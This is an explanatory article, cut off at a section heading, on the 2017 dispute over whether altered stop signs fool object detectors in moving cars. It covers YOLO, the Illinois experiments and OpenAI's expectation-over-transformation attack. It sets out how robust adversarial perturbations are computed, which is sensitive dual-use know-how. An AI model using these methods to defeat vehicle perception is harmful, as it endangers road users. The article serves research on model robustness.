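# The 2017 dispute over whether sign detectors in moving cars resist adversarial examples

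## Sign classifiers, sign detectors and adversarial examples before July 2017

In 2017 researchers in computer vision and computer security disagreed about whether someone could alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car would fail to recognize it. Both sides accepted that a small, calculated change to an image can make a neural network mislabel it, but they disagreed about whether this would work on a moving car, whose camera records the sign from changing distances and angles. In July, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued from experiments at the University of Illinois that an altered sign would fool the car only from a small range of distances. Two papers pointing the other way followed within weeks. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made images that fooled a network at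 many scales and angles, and Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered real stop signs. The Illinois group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). In December both sides reported fooling detectors: Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, and Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*.

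### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier assigns one label to a whole image. The classifiers in this dispute were neural networks, programs whose output depends on a very large number of numerical weights set by training. Eykholt and colleagues built two for road signs using the standard pipeline of the time, which crops the sign out of the photograph, resizes the crop and classifies it. A car's camera captures the whole street, so something else has to find the sign before a sign classifier is of much use to the car. A detector finds the objects in a scene and also labels them, drawing a rectangle called a bounding box around each one.

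Two detectors recur throughout the exchange. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, designed YOLO to predict boxes and labels together, in one pass of one network. YOLO resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and lays a grid of 7 by 7 cells over it. The cell that contains an object's centre is responsible for that object. Each cell predicts two boxes, 98 for the whole image, and each box comes with a confidence, which training pushes toward

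$$\text{confidence} = \Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IOU}$$

IOU, or intersection over union, is the area that the predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the area that the two cover together. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right, the IOU is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. The cell also predicts the probability of each label, given that the cell contains an object. Multiplying that probability by the confidence gives a score for each label in each box.

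In the last step, the program drops every box whose score falls below a threshold set by the user. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score, a process called non-maximum suppression. In their December note, Eykholt and colleagues used YOLO's default threshold of 25 percent, at which a sign with a score of 24 percent is left out of the output just as a sign with a score of zero is.

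A classifier has to give every image a label, so an attacker can fool it only by making it choose a wrong one. A detector drops boxes that score below a threshold, so it can also fail by reporting nothing. But to cause that failure, the attacker has to push the stop-sign score below the threshold in every box that covers the sign, because one remaining box is enough for a detection.

Several of the later experiments used the second version of YOLO, which Redmon and Farhadi (2016) described in *YOLO9000*. Its usual input is 416 pixels square, which the network reduces by a factor of 32 to a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell predicts five boxes, for a total of 845, and unlike in the first version, each box has its own label probabilities.

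*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) split object detection into two stages. In the first, which proposes regions, a small network slides over a map of image features and applies nine template boxes of different sizes and proportions at each position. For each template, it predicts a correction to the box's position and shape and an "objectness" score, the probability that the box holds an object of any kind. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels yields about 20,000 templates. Removing near-duplicates leaves roughly 2,000 proposals, and the 300 or so with the highest scores go on to the second stage, which classifies each region as one of the known objects or as background and refines its box. Faster R-CNN then applies its own confidence and overlap thresholds.

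The two-stage design was slower. In Redmon and Farhadi's comparison, Faster R-CNN processed 5 to 7 frames a second, depending on the network inside it, while the second version of YOLO processed 67 at its usual input size. Speed is a large part of why YOLO appealed to people building cars and robots, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists autonomous driving among its main uses.

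### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output, and the perturbation is the change they added. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that such changes could be too small for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied the simplest way to compute one, the fast gradient sign method:

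$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the image as a list of pixel values, *y* its true label and *θ* the network's weights. *J* is the cost, a number that is low when the network gives the true label a high probability. The attacker uses the gradient ∇ₓ*J* to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the cost. The method uses only the gradient's sign and moves every pixel by the same small amount *ε* in the direction that raises the cost. With *ε* at 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's answer for a photograph without visibly changing the photograph. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reports that the photograph shows a panda and the new answer is "gibbon".

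They argue that such small perturbations are enough because networks behave almost linearly over short distances and images have many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values and the weights have average size *m*. A perturbation that changes every value by *ε*, matching the sign of its weight, changes the score by *εmn*. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, *n* is 150,528, so with *ε* = 0.007 and an illustrative *m* of 0.01 the score moves by about 10.5. If all the weights have that size and the perturbation's signs are random, the typical shift is *εm*√*n*, or about 0.03. The perturbation has a large effect because its pattern matches the weights pixel by pixel, and anything that slides, shrinks or blurs the pattern can disrupt that match.

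Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the method's inventors designed it for speed and did not try to find the smallest change that works. Other methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. They usually fool the network more often, with a subtler pattern.

All of these methods need the gradient, and therefore access to the model. An attack computed with full access to a model's structure and weights is called a white-box attack. Eykholt and colleagues defended assuming such access for someone altering a road sign. They argued that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering, and that people designing defences should consider strong attackers anyway. Szegedy and colleagues had also already observed that an attack built against one model can work on another, which is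 called transfer. In February 2017, five months before the Illinois paper, OpenAI named the altered stop sign as a possible danger to autonomous vehicles.

### Printed images and shifted crops

In the work described so far, the attacker fed the altered pixels straight into the network, but a real sign reaches the network only through a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested whether perturbations still work after being photographed. They computed adversarial versions of photographs for Inception v3, a standard image classifier, and printed them next to the originals on an office printer. They then photographed the sheets with a phone and classified the resulting images. Each condition used 102 images.

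Many adversarial images still fooled the classifier after they were printed and photographed. With the fast method and *ε* = 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the classifier's first answer was right for 36.3 percent of the digital adversarial images and 36.4 percent of the photographs of them, compared with 79.8 percent of the photographed originals. The subtlest method, which pushes the classifier step by step toward its least likely label, cut accuracy to 1 percent on the digital images, but accuracy recovered to 60 percent on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate as the share of working adversarial images that stopped working once printed and photographed. This rate was 12.5 percent for the fast method and 72.2 percent for the subtlest one. The researchers did not try to make the perturbations survive this process, so an attacker could do at least this well.

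Kurakin and colleagues used a handheld phone and deliberately left distance, angle and lighting uncontrolled. But they took every photograph in normal indoor light with the phone pointed "approximately straight at the page". They had also printed QR codes in the corners of each sheet. Software located the codes, warped the photograph until they lay at fixed coordinates, and cut out each picture as a square of the same size as the original. This largely removed the effects of tilt and distance before the classifier received the image, leaving blur, noise, and errors of colour and alignment. The experiment is good evidence that perturbations can survive being printed and photographed, but it provides very little evidence about whether they survive a change of viewpoint.

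There was already some evidence that viewpoint would matter. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) applied classifiers to only part of each adversarial image, a step they called foveation. AlexNet, one of three classifiers they tried, had the correct label among its top five answers for 78.4 percent of clean images and 0.5 percent of adversarial ones. Cropping the adversarial images to the object brought the figure back to 78.0 percent. Removing background clutter might have contributed to that result, so they also computed perturbations for images already cropped to the object, then shifted the crop slightly to let some background in. The shift raised accuracy from 1.8 to 76.8 percent.

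Their explanation builds on the linear picture. If *T* is the crop and *δ* the perturbation, then for small changes the score after cropping is roughly

$$w \cdot T(x) + w \cdot T(\delta)$$

where *w* stands for the weights of the nearly linear network. Training has shown the network objects at many sizes and positions, so the first term holds up when the object moves or grows. Training has never shown it perturbations at many sizes and positions, so the second term shrinks.

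The result is limited, in a way that became important later, because Luo and colleagues used perturbations close to the minimum needed to fool the network, which a slight weakening can make ineffective. After the crop, an attacker had to enlarge the perturbation about fivefold to fool the network again, and up to eightfold with the gradient-sign method. Luo and colleagues also showed that an attacker can compute a perturbation for a given crop, but argued that the defender could then switch to a different crop. They did not test a perturbation computed for many crops at once. Athalye and Sutskever cited their paper and the Illinois one for the claim they set out to examine.

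### What changes as a car approaches a sign

A car driving toward a sign changes the size and position of the sign in the image whether or not anyone designed it to. The basic relation is that of a pinhole camera:

$$\text{width in pixels} = \frac{f \times W}{Z}$$

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *W* the real width of the sign and *Z* its distance ahead. Lu and colleagues list US stop signs of 18, 24 and 30 inches, and the largest is 0.76 m wide. The table takes that sign, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, with the sign standing 3 m to the right of the camera's straight path. The two detector columns apply each detector's usual resizing, to 416 pixels across for the second YOLO and to 600 pixels on the shorter side for Faster R-CNN.

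| Distance ahead | Width in camera image | Width in YOLO's input | Width in Faster R-CNN's input | Offset from image centre | Angle of line of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 19 px | 6 px | 16 px | 75 px | 4° |
| 20 m | 38 px | 12 px | 32 px | 150 px | 9° |
| 10 m | 76 px | 25 px | 63 px | 300 px | 17° |
| 5 m | 152 px | 49 px | 127 px | 600 px | 31° |

The sign's size in the image changes most, with its apparent width growing eightfold between 40 m and 5 m. A stripe 2 cm wide covers half a pixel at 40 m, where the camera blends it into its surroundings, and four pixels at 5 m. A block 20 cm wide still covers five pixels at 40 m. Fine patterns of the kind that the gradient methods produce are therefore likely to be lost at long range, and coarse ones much less so. Detection is also harder at long range. In this example the whole sign is narrower than one cell of YOLO's grid until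 the car is less than 8 m away, and Redmon and colleagues had reported that the first version had difficulty locating small objects precisely. The detector may therefore miss a sign at 40 m for reasons unrelated to an attack.

The sign also moves outward in the image, and at 5 m its far edge is outside the frame. If the sign faces straight back along the road and the camera points straight ahead along it, the octagon keeps its proportions on a flat sensor, even when the line of sight is oblique. The sign looks slanted when it is twisted on its post, the road curves or the car turns. A sign near the middle of the image looks about 6 percent narrower when turned by 20 degrees.

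Lighting and background also vary. Eykholt and colleagues list changes in lighting and weather, and debris on the camera or the sign. They add that an attacker can alter only the sign, while the background changes with the camera's position. The changing background matters more for a detector such as YOLO than for a classifier that receives a tight crop, because YOLO uses features from the entire image to predict each box.

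These changes speed up as the car approaches the sign. At 50 km/h the car covers the 35 m between the first and last rows of the table in 2.5 seconds, or about 75 frames at 30 frames a second. The sign's image grows by about 1 percent per frame at around 40 m and by about 10 percent per frame at around 5 m. Neighbouring frames at long range are nearly identical, so a perturbation that works in one will probably work in the next several.

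## July 2017: the Illinois experiments and the case that a moving car is safe

On 12 July 2017, Lu and colleagues posted the paper that started the exchange. They accepted Kurakin and colleagues' finding that a printed adversarial image can still fool a network through a camera, but objected that such experiments ignore the many distances and angles from which a camera can view a physical object. They tested the effect of both, first with printed sheets indoors and then with a camera in a car, and decided that an altered stop sign would probably not endanger a self-driving car. Their conclusion is milder than their title: "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances".

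### Why a few bad frames would not matter

Lu and colleagues argue that any one perturbation fools a detector only from a small range of distances and angles. A car approaching a stop sign is within that range for only a short part of the approach, so the detector reads the sign correctly in most frames of the video. They conclude that the car's control system can identify the sign with "a simple rolling majority voting algorithm over the frames".

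A rolling majority vote accepts whatever answer the detector gave in more than half of the most recent frames, say the last 31. Suppose a perturbation works only between 12 m and 8 m from the sign. At 50 km/h the car crosses those 4 m in 0.3 seconds, during which a camera recording 30 frames a second takes about 9 pictures. The detector reads the other 22 frames in the window correctly, so the car never loses the sign. If the vote covered only the last 9 frames, the car would lose it for a moment. The vote fails whenever a run of misread frames fills more than half the window. With 31 frames, that takes a perturbation with a range of a little over 7 m, so the argument depends on the range being narrow.

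Majority votes work best when errors are random. If a detector misread each frame independently with a probability of 30 percent, a majority of 15 frames would be wrong only 5 percent of the time. But Lu and colleagues themselves observed that "detector errors are quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent", and consistent errors tend to affect many frames in a row.

The Illinois researchers were also optimistic because of the order in which the frames arrive. They expected attacks to be weaker at long range, so the first frames in which the detector could find the sign should be correct, and the vote would already include many right answers before the perturbation began to work. This order matters because a car has to decide early. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared from 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop, so correct frames that arrive only in the last 10 m come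 too late.

Graese, Rozsa and Boult had made a similar argument nine months earlier, mostly about handwritten digits, in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They took 10,000 fast-gradient-sign images, all of which fooled a small digit classifier, and applied the kinds of change that a scanner or camera introduces. The classifier classified 65 percent of the images correctly after a one-pixel shift, and 78 percent after they trimmed each image from 28 to 27 pixels square and enlarged it again. Adding up its predictions over five slightly different crops, much like voting over frames, raised the figure to 91 percent. They concluded that for text, adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

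These perturbations were barely strong enough to fool the classifier, like those in Luo and colleagues' cropping experiments. Lu and colleagues avoided this weakness by using much larger perturbations than usual.

### How distance erases a fine pattern

Lu and colleagues thought that scale was the main reason why perturbations fail. A small grid of pixels shows how this can happen. The two grids below list only what a perturbation adds to the brightness of each pixel in a patch of the sign. The fine pattern alternates from pixel to pixel, and the coarse one is made of blocks two pixels wide:

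$$\text{fine} = \begin{pmatrix} +8 & -8 & +8 & -8 \\ -8 & +8 & -8 & +8 \\ +8 & -8 & +8 & -8 \\ -8 & +8 & -8 & +8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{coarse} = \begin{pmatrix} +8 & +8 & -8 & -8 \\ +8 & +8 & -8 & -8 \\ -8 & -8 & +8 & +8 \\ -8 & -8 & +8 & +8 \end{pmatrix}$$

From twice the distance, each pixel of the camera covers a square of four of these values and records their average:

$$\text{fine} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{coarse} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} +8 & -8 \\ -8 & +8 \end{pmatrix}$$

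The fine pattern has vanished, but the coarse one is still at full strength. If the camera doubles its distance again, the coarse pattern also averages to zero. A coarser pattern therefore has a longer but still limited range, and blocks three times as wide last until the camera is about three times as far away.

Real perturbations are less regular than a chessboard and fade more gradually as the image shrinks. If the sign of the change at each pixel were random, the average over a square of *k* by *k* pixels would have a typical size of *ε*/*k*. The perturbation of 51 brightness levels that Lu and colleagues used would fall to about 13 levels when the image shrinks fourfold and to about 5 when it shrinks tenfold. The remaining perturbation also no longer lines up with the network weights the attacker computed it for, so its effect on the score should fall faster than its size.

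Later work on hiding pedestrians from detectors supports this account. Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, describe the same averaging in camera hardware. In most cameras, a filter slightly blurs the incoming light, and each sensor on the chip then averages the light that falls on it. At long range, only the broad shapes in a pattern remain. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, add that software repeats this averaging whenever it resizes an image for a detector. They found that patches made of larger areas of uniform colour worked better than earlier designs in both digital and physical tests.

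Kurakin and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2016, when they applied artificial changes to adversarial images without printing them. Changing brightness or contrast removed the adversarial effect from fewer than 5 percent of the images made with the fast method or its basic iterative version. Blur, noise and JPEG compression removed it far more often, and could do so in 80 to 90 percent of the images made with iterative methods, which produce finer perturbations.

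### Printed signs at 0.5 and 1.5 metres

The indoor experiment used 180 photographs of stop signs and three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, and L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine that Szegedy and colleagues had used to find their adversarial examples. Lu and colleagues ran the attacks against both an image classifier and a detector, then tested the results on the YOLO detector. To succeed, a perturbation computed against the classifier therefore had to transfer to a different kind of model.

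Lu and colleagues set *ε* to 51 on the scale of 0 to 255, about three times the largest value in the images that Kurakin and colleagues had printed. Graese and colleagues note that people comparing two images can see differences of 5 to 10 grey levels, so these perturbations were plainly visible. Lu and colleagues also tried smaller perturbations and found them even less effective in the physical world, so the choice of *ε* favoured the attacker.

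They printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and ran YOLO on the photographs. To score the attacks they used the destruction rate, which Kurakin and colleagues had defined for any change *T* made to an image, including printing and photographing it:

$$d = \frac{\text{images read correctly when clean, wrongly when altered, and correctly again after } T}{\text{images read correctly when clean and wrongly when altered}}$$

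If an attack fools the detector on 50 digital images and the detector finds the stop sign in 43 of the photographed prints, the destruction rate is 86 percent. A high rate is bad for the attacker. Lu and colleagues report that it was high in most cases and rose with distance. These are the results that matter most for the argument:

| Result on YOLO | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prints detected | 65% | 28% |
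| Destruction rate, iterative attack | 32% | 86% |
| Destruction rate, fast sign attack made against the classifier | 70% | 22% |

The results for the iterative attack fit the argument. Of the perturbations that had worked digitally, about two thirds still worked when printed and viewed from 0.5 m, but only one in seven did at 1.5 m, even though the perturbations were strong enough for anyone to see.

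YOLO missed about a third of the unaltered printed signs at 0.5 m and almost three quarters at 1.5 m. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, it found every sign at the shorter distance, altered or not, and none at the longer one. They attribute this to YOLO's difficulty with small signs. These misses are a more awkward result because a majority vote needs a detector that is right more than half the time when nobody is attacking it. If YOLO detected an ordinary sign in only 28 percent of successive frames, the rate found at 1.5 m, a majority vote would miss the sign.

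So many misses also raise doubt about the destruction rates, because a detector that rarely finds a sign at 1.5 m can make an attack look successful. For the iterative attack, however, YOLO found 86 percent of the altered prints that entered the calculation, although it found only 28 percent of all clean prints at the same distance. If a perturbation does not make a sign easier to find, the calculation covered at most a third of the signs (0.28 divided by 0.86), and YOLO could find nearly all of those when they were clean. The rise from 32 to 86 percent is therefore still good evidence that distance weakened the perturbation, at least on signs that were easy to detect.

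The distances were short. An A4 sheet is 21 cm wide, while a 30-inch stop sign is 76 cm wide. If a print filled the width of the sheet, it looked as large to the camera at 0.5 m as a real sign does at 1.8 m, and as large at 1.5 m as a real sign does at 5.4 m. A car at 50 km/h travels from 5.4 m to 1.8 m in about a quarter of a second, and by then it is too late to brake for the sign. The experiment shows that the effect weakens with distance, but one must extrapolate to the range at which a car has to make its decision. A fine pattern should be weaker still at that range, though the detector also finds fewer clean signs there.

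#### The attack that improved with distance

In the last row of the table, the trend reverses and the attack works better from farther away. When Lu and colleagues used the fast sign method to make adversarial images against the classifier, YOLO recovered 70 percent of them at 0.5 m but only 22 percent at 1.5 m. They suggest that perturbations computed against the classifier were generally coarser, and so easier for the camera to pick up from a distance.

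YOLO's ordinary misses might instead account for the whole pattern, since the rates of 70 and 22 percent are close to the 65 and 28 percent at which it found the clean prints. That would require the calculation to include many signs that YOLO missed even when clean. The iterative result suggests that the calculation included few, which favours coarseness as the explanation. However, this evidence comes from a single attack at two distances, and Lu and colleagues did not deliberately vary coarseness to test its effect.

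If the Illinois researchers are right about the cause, the result weakens their argument about voting. They expected the first frames of an approach to be the safe ones because attacks weaken with distance. A coarse pattern could reverse the order, making the early votes wrong and the correct ones come only when the car is already close. An attacker who read the paper would also have learned which kind of pattern to look for.

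### The drive toward a printed sign

Lu and colleagues then tested the signs outdoors. They printed two stop signs and their adversarial versions, eight images in all, on two 34-by-44-inch posters and cut them out. They printed another sign and its adversarial versions on two more posters. They drove toward a real stop sign several times, attaching a different print to it for each run. A Logitech webcam on the windshield of their Lincoln MKZ fed a computer in the car, which ran YOLO during the drive and recorded 2 frames a second.

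YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and found the stop sign in all the others. Lu and colleagues attribute those two mistakes to low resolution and the detector's natural errors. In the other runs the altered and unaltered prints gave similar results.

YOLO first detected the real sign from farther away than any of the prints, including the clean ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the prints being smaller, blurrier and less reflective than a real sign. Four equal signs on a poster 34 inches wide can each be at most about 17 inches across. At 10 m, a sign that size looks as small as a 30-inch sign does at nearly 18 m.

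Lu and colleagues explain the lack of errors by saying that the camera was never close enough to pick up the perturbation before the sign left the frame. On that account, the car never came within the range where the detector would misread the sign, so there were no wrong answers for a majority of correct frames to outvote. The drive is useful evidence that these fine perturbations have no effect on a webcam behind a windshield, but it did not test the majority vote.

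The frame rate further limits what the experiment can show. At two frames a second, a car moving at 30 km/h travels 4.2 m between frames and records only about eight frames between 40 m and 5 m from the sign. The camera could pass through a 4 m range in which a perturbation worked without recording a frame there, so Lu and colleagues could have missed a range as narrow as the one they had in mind. For the same reason, two misread frames may indicate more than a momentary error. If they were consecutive, they were half a second apart, and a camera recording 30 frames a second would have taken about 14 more pictures between them.

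The evidence about angle comes from another indoor test, in which Lu and colleagues printed a stop sign and a version altered with the fast sign method on a poster. YOLO generally recognized both from 20 cm to 2 m. At around 20 cm, however, it consistently labeled the altered sign a toilet from one camera angle, though it still recognized the clean sign from there. They infer that a perturbation may work only at a particular angle, and that a moving car would soon pass out of that angle. The consistency of the error makes a real adversarial effect likely, but the test used a single print, and no car camera comes within 20 cm of a stop sign. Lu and colleagues call the test simple and leave a thorough study of angles to future work.

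### Attacks built for a single view

None of the three attacks was designed for a moving camera. Each computed a perturbation from a digital image without accounting for how the sign would look from other distances or angles, so it was to be expected that the perturbations would fail at other distances.

Lu and colleagues conceded that their attack on the detector had another weakness. It tried to disturb every number in YOLO's output, including the positions and sizes of boxes. The first version of YOLO, with the 80 labels of the COCO image collection, outputs 4,410 numbers. Only 49 of them are probabilities for a stop sign, one for each cell of the grid. Much of the attack therefore targeted numbers that had little to do with whether the car would detect the sign. Lu and colleagues proposed to attack only the stop-sign values in future, and when they did fool detectors in December, they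 minimized only the stop-sign score, averaged over many frames.

Other researchers raised the same point within days. Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* quotes Ian Goodfellow, the first author of the fast gradient sign paper, as saying that in the Illinois results "the adversarial examples do clearly interfere" with the detector. The results for the iterative prints at 0.5 m support this. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University agreed, and added that a more sophisticated attacker would probably craft a pattern to work at different angles. David Forsyth, the Illinois professor among the paper's four authors, told Quartz that they had examined the small question of whether straightforward, traditional adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars. He said, "The correct conclusion is 'more research is needed.'"

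The paper has held up well on that small question. Athalye and Sutskever tried to reproduce the finding two weeks later and agreed that adversarial examples made in the usual way stop working after small changes of view. Yuan and Zhang (2026) provide much more systematic evidence in *AdvScene*. They built three-dimensional reconstructions of real places from photographs, fixed an adversarial patch to an object in each reconstruction, and rendered the scene from many viewpoints. They tested patches in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, with more than 2,400 images for each scene. Patches that worked from the view they were made for often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. In seven real places where they also photographed physical patches, the success rates in the reconstructions were 99.3 percent consistent with those in the photographs.

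Yuan and Zhang also found that the range widens when the attacker optimizes the patch over many sampled views. So the narrow range in the Illinois argument depends on how the attacker made the perturbation, which a car's designer cannot control. The July experiments support the claim that the methods of the time would seldom fool a detector in a moving car. The reassurance in the title required the stronger claim that no method would do much better, and Lu and colleagues had no evidence for it. By October they were describing the July paper more modestly, saying that they had found such signs difficult to build and had speculated that changes of scale and angle were the reason.

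There was some reason to think a better method might be hard to find, because a pattern that works at every distance has to satisfy several demands at once. Cheng and colleagues later ran into this problem when they optimized patterns against pedestrian detectors for distances from 4 m to 40 m. The broad shapes that worked best up close differed from those that worked best far away, and improving one tended to worsen the other. They eased the conflict by reserving the broad shapes for long range and using fine texture, which only a nearby camera can resolve, for short range.

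In July 2017 nobody had shown whether any such compromise was possible for a stop sign. Lu and colleagues presented this as the important open problem: "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?" They wrote that a method for doing so should reveal a great deal about how deep networks represent patterns, but that if it could not be done, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical effect. Five days later, Athalye (2017) used a picture of a cat in *Robust adversarial inputs* to show that it could be done for classifiers.

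## July 2017: OpenAI's images that fool a classifier at many scales and angles

The cat picture appeared on OpenAI's website on 17 July 2017. In the accompanying post, Athalye challenged "a claim from last week" that self-driving cars would be hard to trick because their cameras capture objects at many scales and from many angles. On 24 July he and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, released the paper explaining the method. They accepted that ordinary perturbations fail when the view changes, but argued that others could still work.

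### A zoom of 0.2 percent

Athalye's example of an ordinary adversarial image is very fragile. He perturbed a photograph of a tabby cat until Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the more probable label again. In a picture 299 pixels across, Inception v3's input size, this zoom shifts each pixel sideways by at most about 0.3 pixels. The image of a stop sign 40 m away grows by the same proportion when the car moves 8 cm closer, and a car at 50 km/h moves 46 cm between frames. So a perturbation this fragile could fail from one frame to the next, even at long range, where neighbouring frames look almost the same.

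Luo and colleagues had traced this kind of fragility to the way networks are trained. Athalye suspected attackers had simply not tried to prevent it.

### Expectation over transformation, step by step

The method that Athalye and Sutskever proposed is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. The clearest derivation comes from Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, which starts from an attack on a single view. The attacker picks a target label *ŷ* and looks for the image that makes the network most confident of it, without changing any pixel by more than *ε*:

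$$\max_{x_{adv}} \ \log P(\hat{y} \mid x_{adv}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

A program solves this by repeatedly moving the image a small step along the gradient of the log probability, then bringing any pixel that has changed by more than *ε* back within that limit. With *ε* at 2/255 and "guacamole" as the target, 100 steps brought the network's confidence in that label to about 99 percent, and the cat looked unchanged. But the attack no longer worked when Athalye rotated the picture by 22.5 degrees.

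The second step changes what the program maximizes. Let *t* be a change of view, such as a rotation by some angle, and *T* the distribution from which the attacker draws such changes. The new objective is the average log probability of the target over all of them:

$$\max_{x_{adv}} \ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x_{adv}))\right]$$

The logarithm penalizes failures heavily. Suppose one pattern gives the target a probability of 0.9 in one view and 0.001 in another, while a second pattern gives it 0.4 in both. The first has the higher average probability, but its average log probability is −3.5, compared with −0.9 for the second. The program therefore selects the second pattern, which works moderately well in both views.

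To climb this objective, the program needs its gradient, and the third step makes that possible by exchanging the gradient and the expectation:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x_{adv}))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla \log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x_{adv}))\right]$$

For a finite list of views, this is the rule that the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. For a continuous range of views, the function must be sufficiently smooth, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats neural networks as smooth enough. The program must also differentiate through the change of view, which is easy here because cropping only selects pixels and rescaling only takes weighted averages of them.

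Nobody can compute the gradient for infinitely many views, so the last step estimates it from *n* random ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla \log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x_{adv}))\right] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \log P(\hat{y} \mid t_i(x_{adv}))$$

At each of 300 steps, Athalye's program drew 10 new random rotations of up to 45 degrees either way, for a total of 3,000 angles. He then compared the resulting image with the single-view image at 301 angles across that range, and the new image still fooled the classifier when rotated.

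A larger *n* gives a better estimate but takes more computation. *DRIFT* (2025) uses EOT to attack a classifier with a randomized defence. It reports that increasing the samples per step from 10 to 20 lowered the classifier's accuracy by a further 1.1 percentage points at a perturbation limit of 1/255, and by a further 6.3 points at 8/255.

### The price of working in every view

A made-up example with four pixels shows what the averaging does. Each number is how much the target's score rises when the attacker brightens that pixel by one unit. Darkening the pixel has the opposite effect.

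| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View A | +4 | −3 | +2 | +1 |
| View B | −3 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 | +2 | +1 |

An attacker who considers only view A darkens pixel 2 and brightens the others, which raises the score by 10 in view A but lowers it by 4 in view B. An attacker who averages over both views brightens all four pixels, which raises the score by 4 in each view.

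The averaged pattern works in both views, but in view A it is less than half as strong as the pattern made for that view. To gain 10 points in both views, the attacker would have to change every pixel by 2.5 units instead of one. Robustness to more views generally requires a larger perturbation or a network that a small perturbation can fool. In his guide, Athalye set the perturbation limit at 8/255 for the cat image designed to withstand rotation, four times the limit for the one designed for a single view.

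### Zooming from 1x to 5x

Athalye and Sutskever compared three attacks on Inception v3, each with "oil filter" as the target and a perturbation limit of 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do in Athalye's guide, that limit is about 13 of 255 brightness levels, a quarter of what the Illinois group had allowed. They classified each resulting image at zooms from 1x to 5x.

| Attack | Views used to compute the perturbation | Where it worked |
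|---|---|---|
| Single view | 1x | At 1x only |
| Fixed views | Five chosen scales | At the five scales, but not between them |
| EOT | Random scales from 1x to 5x | Across the range |

The attack on five fixed scales is the most informative of the three for a moving car. It shows that one image can be adversarial at several quite different sizes, but a camera on a car also records the sign at all the sizes in between. The sign's image grows fivefold as the car drives from 25 m to 5 m away, which takes 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h, or about 43 frames. If the perturbation worked only very close to each of its five scales, it would fool the classifier in perhaps five of those frames, and the majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed would discard them.

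The five-scale attack fails because the program found a pattern that fitted only those five views, much as a network trained on too few pictures does badly on new ones. EOT almost never draws exactly the same scale twice, so a pattern can keep raising the average only if it also works at the scales in between. An attacker who wants to fool a moving camera must therefore cover the range densely, since a few well-chosen distances may not be enough.

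Athalye also got the attack to work at all the desired scales when he changed only the cat's pixels and not the background. This matters for signs because an attacker can paint a sign but not the street behind it.

The fivefold range is impressive, but it starts from a large picture. At 1x the cat picture fills the classifier's input, which is 299 pixels across. With the camera assumed in the earlier table of distances, a 30-inch stop sign is that wide only at about 2.5 m, and a fivefold zoom from there would put the camera half a metre from the sign. Zooming in also enlarges the perturbation, whereas Lu and colleagues had argued that distance shrinks it until the camera averages it away. The comparison is strong evidence that a pattern can keep fooling a classifier through a continuous change of scale, but much weaker evidence about a sign that covers only 20 or 40 pixels.

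### Rotation, a printed cat and visible artifacts

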